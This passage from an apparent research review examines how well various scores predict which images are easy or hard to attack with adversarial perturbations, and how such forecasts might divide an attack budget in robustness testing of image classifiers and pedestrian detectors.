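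Levy and colleagues tested the score on 25 pairs of substitute and target networks for ImageNet. On average, a third of the PGD examples fooled the target, but 98% of the highest-scoring twentieth did, and the figure for that twentieth was at least 93% in every pair. FGSM and the momentum attack gave similar results.

They also scored the clean images, using either the substitute's confidence or its sensitivity to random noise. Across four datasets, these scores gave a useful ranking for only 45 of 100 pairs of networks, and only for picking a single image. This suggests that a finished adversarial example is much more informative than the image it came from. But expected transferability also used three extra models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the example itself.

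### How much confidence already tells

The predictor by Raina and Gales starts from the clean image. Three known networks each convert the image into an internal representation, and a small network with one hidden layer uses that to predict whether the image is easy to attack. A second set of predictors predicts which images are hard to attack. Raina and Gales trained them on the distances FGSM needed, then tested them on an unseen wide residual network using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

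They compared the predictor with the average confidence of the same three networks. Their measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of flagged images that are correct, and the share of the relevant images that the predictor flags. The table gives the results for images that were easy or hard for PGD on all four networks:

| Images to find | Dataset | Average confidence | Trained predictor |
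|---|---|---|---|
| easy to attack | CIFAR-10 | 0.754 | 0.777 |
| easy to attack | CIFAR-100 | 0.871 | 0.893 |
| hard to attack | CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| hard to attack | CIFAR-100 | 0.006 | 0.233 |

Confidence was nearly as good as the predictor at finding easy images but almost useless for finding hard ones. This difference is partly because F1 depends on how common each kind of image is. If 70% of images were easy to attack, labeling every image as easy would give an F1 score of 0.82, so the high scores in the table may be largely due to the number of easy images. Hard images may be rare, which would make low scores more likely.

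Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate substitute for distance to the boundary. That holds for the images in the table. But for images that were hard to attack on the unseen network, whether or not they were hard on the others, average confidence did better than the predictor on CIFAR-10 (0.291 against 0.146). The pedestrian study lacks a comparison with confidence. Such a comparison should report easy and hard images separately, because confidence might fail to separate pedestrians that take 50 steps to attack from those that take 200.

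The zero gradient percentage probably also reflects confidence. In a two-class model with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the loss is the slope of the logit difference multiplied by one minus the confidence in the true label. This factor is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99. If the logit difference changes by 0.01 per unit change in some pixel, the loss changes by 0.005 at the lower confidence and 0.0001 at the higher. With a threshold of 0.001, the loss gradient for that pixel counts as zero only in the more confident image, even though the slope is the same in both.

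The percentage is also related to the ℓ∞ first-order estimate, which is usually smaller when many of the slopes are nonzero. Counting the slopes ignores their size, but Karunanayake and colleagues found that the percentage carries over between network architectures. A count of near-zero slopes may depend less on the details of one network than an exact distance does. However, it would fail under gradient masking, like the other gradient scores.

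### A score without a classifier

To compute object texture intensity, the user outlines the main object, applies a standard edge filter to the image, adds up the absolute values of the filter's output inside the outline, and divides by the number of values in the whole image. A low score means the object is small, faint or smooth, and Liang and colleagues expect such images to be easier to attack. The score needs no classifier, and so no confidence or gradients, although for ImageNet they used a neural network to find the object.

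They ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and attacked the tenth with the lowest scores. Compared with random selection, the average success rate rose by these amounts:

| Setting | Attacks | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One substitute model, any wrong label | 6 | 13.39 |
| One substitute model, a particular wrong label | 4 | 6.79 |
| Several substitute models at once | 4 | 13.55 |
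| Adversarially trained targets | 6 | 12.24 |

The same six attacks appear in the first and last rows. The object's area alone was usually a better predictor than the texture of the whole image, and the combined score was better than either.

Part of these gains may come from images the target model already got wrong before the attack. Liang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model's answer is wrong, and they do not mention excluding such images. They also argue that small objects and weak textures make images harder to classify. Suppose a network misclassifies 20% of all clean images but 30% of those with low scores, and an attack succeeds on 60% of the rest in both groups. The measured success rate would be 68% for all images and 72% for low-scoring ones, a gain of four points even though the attack works equally well on both. If the attack succeeds on only 20% of the rest,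 as it might with an adversarially trained network, the gain would be eight points. Levy and colleagues avoided this problem by removing misclassified images first.

Liang and colleagues also ran two query-based attacks, ADBA and TtBA, on 1,000 images. The images with low scores needed smaller perturbations, measured in the ℓ∞ norm for ADBA and the ℓ2 norm for TtBA. This is useful evidence because the attacks don't use the target's gradients. But they plot only the size of the perturbations, not the number of queries, so the experiment doesn't show whether low-scoring images take less effort to attack.

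### Boundary curvature from labels alone

Attackers who see only labels can also estimate the shape of the boundary. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, does this during CGBA, the attack that searches along a semicircle. The method, dynamic curvature estimation, works as follows:

1. Let CGBA find a new boundary point in a plane that also contains the original image and the previous boundary point.
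2. Assume that the boundary between the two points is an arc of a circle. Many circles pass through both points, each with a different curvature.
3. Mark the point on each circle that is closest to the original image. Together these points form a curve.
4. Search along the curve for the place where the label changes. This point belongs to one particular circle, and its curvature is the estimate.

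Sun used targeted attacks to compare standard networks with adversarially trained ones, grouping boundary points by their distance from the original image. On ImageNet, the boundary of a standard ResNet-50 was 11 to 22 times as curved as those of three adversarially trained versions at ℓ2 distances of 30 to 40, and three to four times as curved at 70 to 80. Paiton and colleagues used gradients and much closer boundary points, and also found that adversarial training flattens the boundary, so the two results support each other.

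The relationship between boundary curvature and robustness was weaker among the robust networks. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, 83.7%, had a slightly more curved boundary than one with 78.8%. Networks trained to withstand ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise had slightly flatter boundaries than the standard network, but their curvature wasn't closely related to how well they withstood corruption.

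A more curved boundary went with less robustness across networks, but with slower attacks across attack goals. At distances of 10 to 20 on ImageNet, the boundary was about ten times as curved for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones, yet untargeted attacks converge faster. Sun warns against treating curvature as an indicator of how fast an attack converges or how often it succeeds.

The estimates are also too noisy to score individual images well. In a test on CIFAR-10, their logarithms had a standard deviation of about 1.1, or a factor of three in either direction. The average curvature fell by about a quarter when the attack began with 40 queries instead of ten for estimating the boundary's normal. Using the curvature to guide the attack helped only a little. After 1,000 queries on ImageNet, the average ℓ2 change was 62.8, compared with 63.9 for CGBA-H, the version of CGBA for curved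 boundaries.

### Whether different attacks find the same images hard

The best evidence on this question comes from rank correlations in an appendix by Raina and Gales. On three networks for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they measured the smallest change that FGSM and five other attacks each needed to make the network misclassify each image. The correlation with FGSM was 0.84 to 0.95 for PGD and 0.87 to 0.95 for BIM, which both take steps similar to FGSM's. It was almost as high for three attacks that work quite differently: 0.82 to 0.95 for Carlini-Wagner; 0.83 to 0.94 for L-BFGS, an early optimisation attack; and 0.84 to 0.91 for JSMA, which changes only the most sensitive pixels.

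All of these attacks use the network's gradients, and Raina and Gales compared them only with FGSM, not with each other. On the CIFAR-10 network where FGSM correlated least with the Carlini-Wagner attack, that correlation was 0.82, and FGSM's correlation with PGD was 0.85. The correlation between PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack on that network could then be anything from 0.39 to almost 1, by the formula used for the pedestrian study.

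Still, the results show that the input strongly affects distance across a fairly varied group of white-box attacks. It may affect step counts less. For the driving scenes in the pedestrian study, the correlation between PGD's and TOG's step counts can't be above 0.77, though this isn't a direct comparison because the networks and tasks differ.

Results on transfer attacks also suggest that some images are easier to attack across algorithms. Liang and colleagues used one fixed ranking for all their attacks, so the same images were easier targets for many different algorithms, setting aside any effect of clean errors. Levy and colleagues found that choosing the best image helped more than choosing the best of 27 perturbations for a given image. Differences between images therefore seem to matter more than differences between runs of PGD, which produced all 27 perturbations from different starting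 points and settings.

Chance limits how well any clean-image score can predict individual transfer attacks. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compares two substitute models that differ only in their random starting weights. With the same attack settings, adversarial examples from the two models had the same outcome on the target only about 80% of the time. A clean-image score that ignores those weights makes the same prediction for both models, so it must be wrong about one of them whenever the outcomes differ. Its average accuracy therefore can't exceed about 90%.

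These experiments could not have shown much about how many steps an attack needs. The attacks in the ACTS study stopped after three steps, and the version of PGD that Raina and Gales used stopped after eight, so a count of steps to first success would have had only a few possible values. Evidence is easier to get for query-based attacks, because ADBA and TtBA already use a sequence of queries on each image. Recording how many queries each attack takes to bring the perturbation within a fixed limit would show whether the images that need larger perturbations also need more queries.

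## Using the forecast to divide an attack budget

Robustness testers usually set the same maximum number of iterations for every input, which takes a lot of computation. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, cite a long-standing recommendation of at least 1,000 PGD iterations per image. They estimate that a test of that length on ImageNet takes as many passes through the model as 100 rounds of training. AutoAttack can take 100 times as much computation as a 20-step PGD attack, according to *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022).

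A tester who knew how many iterations each input needed could break more inputs with the same computation. Xu and colleagues tried to do this by using Quad-CLEVER to set a separate iteration limit for each image.

### From a score to a cap

Their main routing rule works as follows:

1. Take the logarithm of the image's score, after adding a small constant so that a score of zero causes no trouble.
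2. Rescale the logarithms so that the 5th percentile becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. Set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Call the result ρ.
3. Compute the cap as K = K_min + (K_max − K_min) · ρ^γ, and round it to the nearest ten.

Suppose the 5th percentile of the scores is 0.01, the 95th is 1, and the caps run from 10 to 200 iterations. On a logarithmic scale, a score of 0.063 is 40% of the way from 0.01 to 1, so ρ is 0.4. With γ = 1, the default, the formula gives a cap of 86, which rounds to 90. With γ = 2, it gives 40. A larger γ moves most caps towards the minimum and keeps large caps for the images with the highest scores. Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that divides the images into three groups and sets one cap for each group.

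Doubling every score adds the same amount to every logarithm, so it would leave the caps almost unchanged. The rule therefore works even if the scores are all wrong by the same factor, but the caps may be far from the number of steps each image needs. With normalised steps of 0.005 and a straight path, distances of 0.01, 0.063 and 1 take 2, 13 and 200 steps. At γ = 1, the caps are 10, 90 and 200, so the attack on the middle image may use nearly seven times as many steps as it needs.

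### Results against three baselines

Xu and colleagues compared routing with three alternatives. The first shuffles the routed caps randomly among the images. The second gives every image a uniform cap close to the average routed one. The third uses results from a series of attacks with fixed limits, and reads off the success rate at the same average number of iterations. The table shows how many percentage points routing gained over each, and how many iterations per image it saved at the same success rate as a fixed limit:

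| Dataset | Attack | Over shuffled caps | Over a uniform cap | Over fixed limits | Iterations saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | PGD | +5.78 | +3.45 | +3.08 | 11.42 |
| BDD100K | TOG | +5.00 | +2.52 | +1.50 | 2.36 |
| EventPed | PGD | +1.69 | −0.41 | +0.58 | 2.25 |
| EventPed | TOG | +0.07 | +2.67 | +0.92 | 2.13 |

The comparison with shuffled caps separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of varying the caps. The gain over shuffled caps is the largest in three of the four rows, but it matters least in practice because nobody would assign caps at random. On BDD100K, the ranking clearly helped. On EventPed with TOG, it added only 0.07 points, or about two images if the test set had 2,400. Nearly all of the 2.67-point gain over a uniform cap therefore came from varying the caps.

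This is surprising, because the score ranked TOG's step counts better on EventPed than on BDD100K. Besides a good ranking, routing evidently requires that the extra iterations go to images the attack can break with them.

The last two baselines both give every image the same limit and seem to differ only in how Xu and colleagues matched the amount of computation. Yet the gains over the two baselines differ by up to 1.75 points, so a gain of about one point may depend as much on the matching as on the routing.

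The count of saved iterations also excludes the computation used for the forecast. Quad-CLEVER takes about as much computation as a few PGD steps for each detected person. In three of the four rows, routing saved only two or three iterations per image, so the forecast may have used more computation than it saved. Only the saving of 11.42 iterations is clearly worthwhile, and even that would shrink on images with many people.

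### What early stopping changes

Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to routing, which they say shifts unnecessary work on easy images to hard ones, where it is useful. But an attack that stops at its first success already avoids unnecessary work on easy images. Doldo and colleagues point out that the standard PGD implementations in three popular software libraries don't check for success along the way, so they run every iteration even if the third one succeeds. Adding the check saves the remaining iterations without any forecast.

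With early stopping, the only iterations left to save are those spent on inputs that don't break. Suppose three inputs need 5, 80 and more than 500 steps:

| Plan | Steps used | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 100 | 5 + 80 + 100 = 185 | 2 |
| Caps of 10, 100 and 200 | 5 + 80 + 200 = 285 | 2 |
| Drop the third input | 5 + 80 = 85 | 2 |

The second plan follows the forecast perfectly but uses the most steps. If the third input needed 150 steps, the caps and a fixed limit of 200 would both give three successes in 235 steps. In general, if every breakable input gets a cap at least as large as it needs, and every other input gets K_max, routing runs the same steps as a fixed limit of K_max.

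Routing can save steps even when the forecast is wrong. If an image has a low score but the attack gets stuck on it, routing stops the attack after 10 steps, where a fixed limit might allow 200. Such images should be rare if the score ranks PGD's step counts as well as Quad-CLEVER did on BDD100K, so stopping early on them can't easily explain a saving of 11 iterations per image.

The way Xu and colleagues counted iterations may explain this. They define their measure as the average number of iterations allocated to each image, but label the results as the average number executed. If the savings are measured in allocated iterations, they include steps that an attack with early stopping would never have run.

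Early stopping also makes the comparison with shuffled caps less fair. If the three inputs above get caps of 200, 10 and 100, the attack uses 115 steps and succeeds once, compared with 285 steps and two successes for the routed caps. Shuffling lowers the success rate, but it also lowers the number of steps, because the large caps go to inputs that stop early. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the number of iterations run may differ, but call the difference slight.

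On adversarially trained image classifiers, almost all of an attack's computation goes to images it never breaks. In a test by Doldo and colleagues on one ImageNet model, PGD with early stopping and a limit of 1,000 iterations per image used 29.1 million iterations. About 99.9% of them went to the 58% of images that the model still classified correctly at the end. The other images used so few iterations that even a perfect forecast of how many steps each needed could have saved almost nothing. Nearly all the possible savings would have come from predicting which images would never break.

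### Giving up during the run

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) takes the opposite approach to routing and gives the fewest iterations to the images that are hardest to attack. The attack restarts repeatedly from new starting points. Before each restart, it ranks the images by their current margin, computed from logits, and drops those with the largest margins. The share it drops rises by ten percentage points per restart until it reaches 90%, and then more slowly to 97%. The number of iterations per restart for each remaining image also rises, from 25 to 50.

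The two approaches conflict partly because their definitions of a hard image differ. Liu and colleagues call an image hard if it survives 2,000 iterations, so more of the same attack is probably useless. In the pedestrian study, many of the hardest images broke after about a hundred steps. Dividing a budget well depends on the chance that further steps will succeed. This chance can be low for both the easiest images, which have already broken, and the hardest.

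The adaptive attack found slightly lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all of the nearly 50 defended models tested, with about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes. Much of the improvement came from better starting points, which the attack learns from its early successes. In a separate test with 500 PGD iterations per image, Liu and colleagues added the dropping rule to an attack that already had these starting points. This lowered robust accuracy by 0.04 to 0.14 points on three models and by 1.36 points on a fourth.

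Doldo and colleagues found a way to stop PGD early without changing its result. On images it doesn't break, PGD with an ℓ∞ limit often ends up cycling through the same few perturbations at the edge of the allowed region. If the attack uses no momentum or randomness, returning to an earlier perturbation means it will repeat the same cycle forever, so it can stop.

This check reduced the total number of iterations by 90% to 92% on four of five ImageNet models and by 42% on the fifth. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the reduction was more than 95% on four models, 46% on another, and less than 2% on the remaining two. The check would probably be less useful in the pedestrian study, because ℓ2 steps can go in any direction and rarely return to exactly the same point.

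The first few steps of an attack can also replace a forecast. The median successful attack took three iterations on 11 of the 12 classifiers and two on the other. Computing Quad-CLEVER for these images would take about as long as attacking them. A forecast is more useful when steps are small. Doldo and colleagues used steps of a quarter of the perturbation limit, while the pedestrian study used steps of 1/400 of it. A tester of pedestrian detectors might save more by starting with larger steps than by routing.

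### Where to spend the saved iterations

Running more iterations of the same attack on images that have resisted it often achieves little. Doldo and colleagues restarted PGD from a random point whenever it began to repeat itself, with up to 500 iterations per image in total. On seven CIFAR models, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with stopping when it first repeated.

Changing the attack can help much more. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, ran 100-step PGD on 11 ImageNet models with two losses, cross-entropy and the probability margin. On one model, robust accuracy was 67.6% with cross-entropy but 59.2% with the probability margin. On the other ten, the margin loss lowered it by 1 to 3 points. An attack built on this loss came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29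 models tested, in about 3% of the running time.

Scionis and colleagues divide a budget among attacks instead of inputs. They start every attack at zero queries, then repeatedly add queries where each one most reduces the gap between the perturbations found and the smallest known ones. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, because running them for longer rarely finds a smaller perturbation. The same principle would suit inputs. A tester would give the next iterations to the image where each iteration has the best chance of producing a successful attack, which a difficulty score alone doesn't measure.

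### Choosing images for a query-based attack

An attacker who needs only a certain number of adversarial examples can start with the easiest images. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) compares several ways to find those images when queries to the target must be kept to a minimum. The attacker first runs PGD on local models and submits each result to the target once. If a result doesn't fool the target, the attacker continues from it with AutoZOOM, which estimates gradients from the target's confidence scores.

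The attacker can order the remaining images in two ways. One uses only the local models and favours images that fooled more of them and needed fewer PGD steps. The other uses the target's answer to the single query and favours images with a small margin. The table shows how many queries AutoZOOM needed to find 10 or 100 more adversarial examples against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network:

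| Order | 10 more examples | 100 more examples |
|---|---|---|
| Target's margin after one query | 1,248 | 6,229 |
| PGD on local models | 3,465 | 51,962 |
| Random | 26,336 | 301,635 |

The middle row is useful evidence that difficulty carries over between attacks. PGD's results on some models predicted which images would need few queries from AutoZOOM, a different kind of attack, on another model. But AutoZOOM started from PGD's results, so the two attacks weren't independent. A single query to the target was also a better guide than PGD's results, and its advantage grew as the attacker needed more examples.

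Suya and colleagues also ran AutoZOOM directly from the clean images, ordering them by the margin in log-probabilities, which takes one query per image and no gradient to compute. Finding 100 adversarial examples on the same network took 3,502 queries in this order, 261,883 in random order, and 2,002 in the best order, chosen in hindsight. The 3,502 queries probably include 1,000 used to compute the margins.

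The margin alone picked out the easiest tenth of the images almost as well as perfect knowledge would have. The missing comparison between Quad-CLEVER and the detector's confidence therefore matters more, because confidence might have been enough to allocate the iterations.

The margin worked much less well on ImageNet, where the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label. Among 100 images, finding the first adversarial example took 32,490 queries in margin order and 22,178 in random order. Finding ten took 257,594 in margin order and 421,365 in random order. Suya and colleagues suspect that ImageNet models overfit to natural images, so their confidence on a clean image is a poor guide to how many queries an attack will need.

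### Choosing which class to aim at

The first-order estimate can also help divide a budget among the possible wrong classes for one image. AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim at the nine classes with the highest logits after the predicted one. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the easiest wrong class to reach may not be among those nine.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, choose target classes by estimated distance instead. Their method, Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting (MALT), ranks the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits by DeepFool's ratio, the gap in logits divided by the norm of the difference in gradients. Unlike DeepFool, it computes the ratio only once, at the clean image. It then attacks the nine classes with the smallest ratios, using up to 100 iterations of APGD, a version of PGD with momentum and an adaptive step size. On two ImageNet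 images that AutoAttack failed to break, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits.

MALT ran about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. It takes at most 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, including 100 to rank the classes, while AutoAttack takes up to 9,727. Only 1,800 of AutoAttack's passes are for its own APGD attacks on nine classes, so MALT is faster because it leaves out AutoAttack's other attacks. Its better choice of classes lets it do this without losing any successes.

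In the experiments, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke, plus a few more. On ImageNet, it lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points, or one to three images out of 5,000. Ranking all 1,000 classes instead of 100 made no difference on the model where Melamed and colleagues tried it. They derived the ranking rule for ℓ2 distance but tested it with ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient difference would be the natural choice for those attacks, so using it might improve the rule.

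The ranking is useful only if the gradients at the clean image remain accurate near the boundary. Melamed and colleagues argue that the gradient changes little relative to its size between the clean image and a typical adversarial example, a distance they call the mesoscopic scale.

They prove a version of this for two-layer networks whose training data lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Training changes the first layer's weights only within that subspace, so the weights' components perpendicular to it keep their random starting values. A wide random network is nearly linear over such distances. The proof also requires a smooth activation function whose slope never gets close to zero, which rules out ReLU.

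To test for near-linearity in large networks, Melamed and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed on the way to the perturbation limit. It changed very little in random directions and more in adversarial ones. The relative change in adversarial directions was similar on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many dimensions. They take this as support for near-linearity, since their theory requires that the change not grow with the number of dimensions.

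Near-linearity seems to be weakest on the images that are hardest to attack. On one image that AutoAttack failed to break, the logits followed a less linear path than on easier images, and Melamed and colleagues suspect that this is typical. MALT can tolerate some error because the right target class only has to be among the first nine. A routing rule is more sensitive to error because it gives the most iterations to the images with the highest scores, where the forecast may be least accurate.

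### When the forecast is wrong

A wrong forecast wastes some effort for an attacker with many images to choose from, but it can change a tester's result. If an image gets too few iterations, the tester counts it as robust although a longer attack would have broken it. Suppose an attack with a limit of 500 steps would break 600 of 1,000 images, but the forecast causes it to stop too early on 30 of them. The tester then reports a robust accuracy of 43% instead of 40%. Any error caused by capping iterations below the full limit overstates robust accuracy. These caps can also distort a comparison between models, since the model with less predictable images will look more robust.

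Gradient masking can also distort the score. If the score is too high, routing assigns the largest caps to an attack that can't make progress. If it is too low, the attack stops early and the image is counted as robust.

A tester can avoid the error by using the forecast only to decide which images to attack first, and still running every image to the full limit or until PGD starts to repeat itself. If that takes too much compute, the tester can estimate the error by running a random sample of the images that reached a lower cap to the full limit. For example, if 500 images reached their caps and 4 of a random 100 then break, about 20 of the 500 are probably not robust at the full limit.
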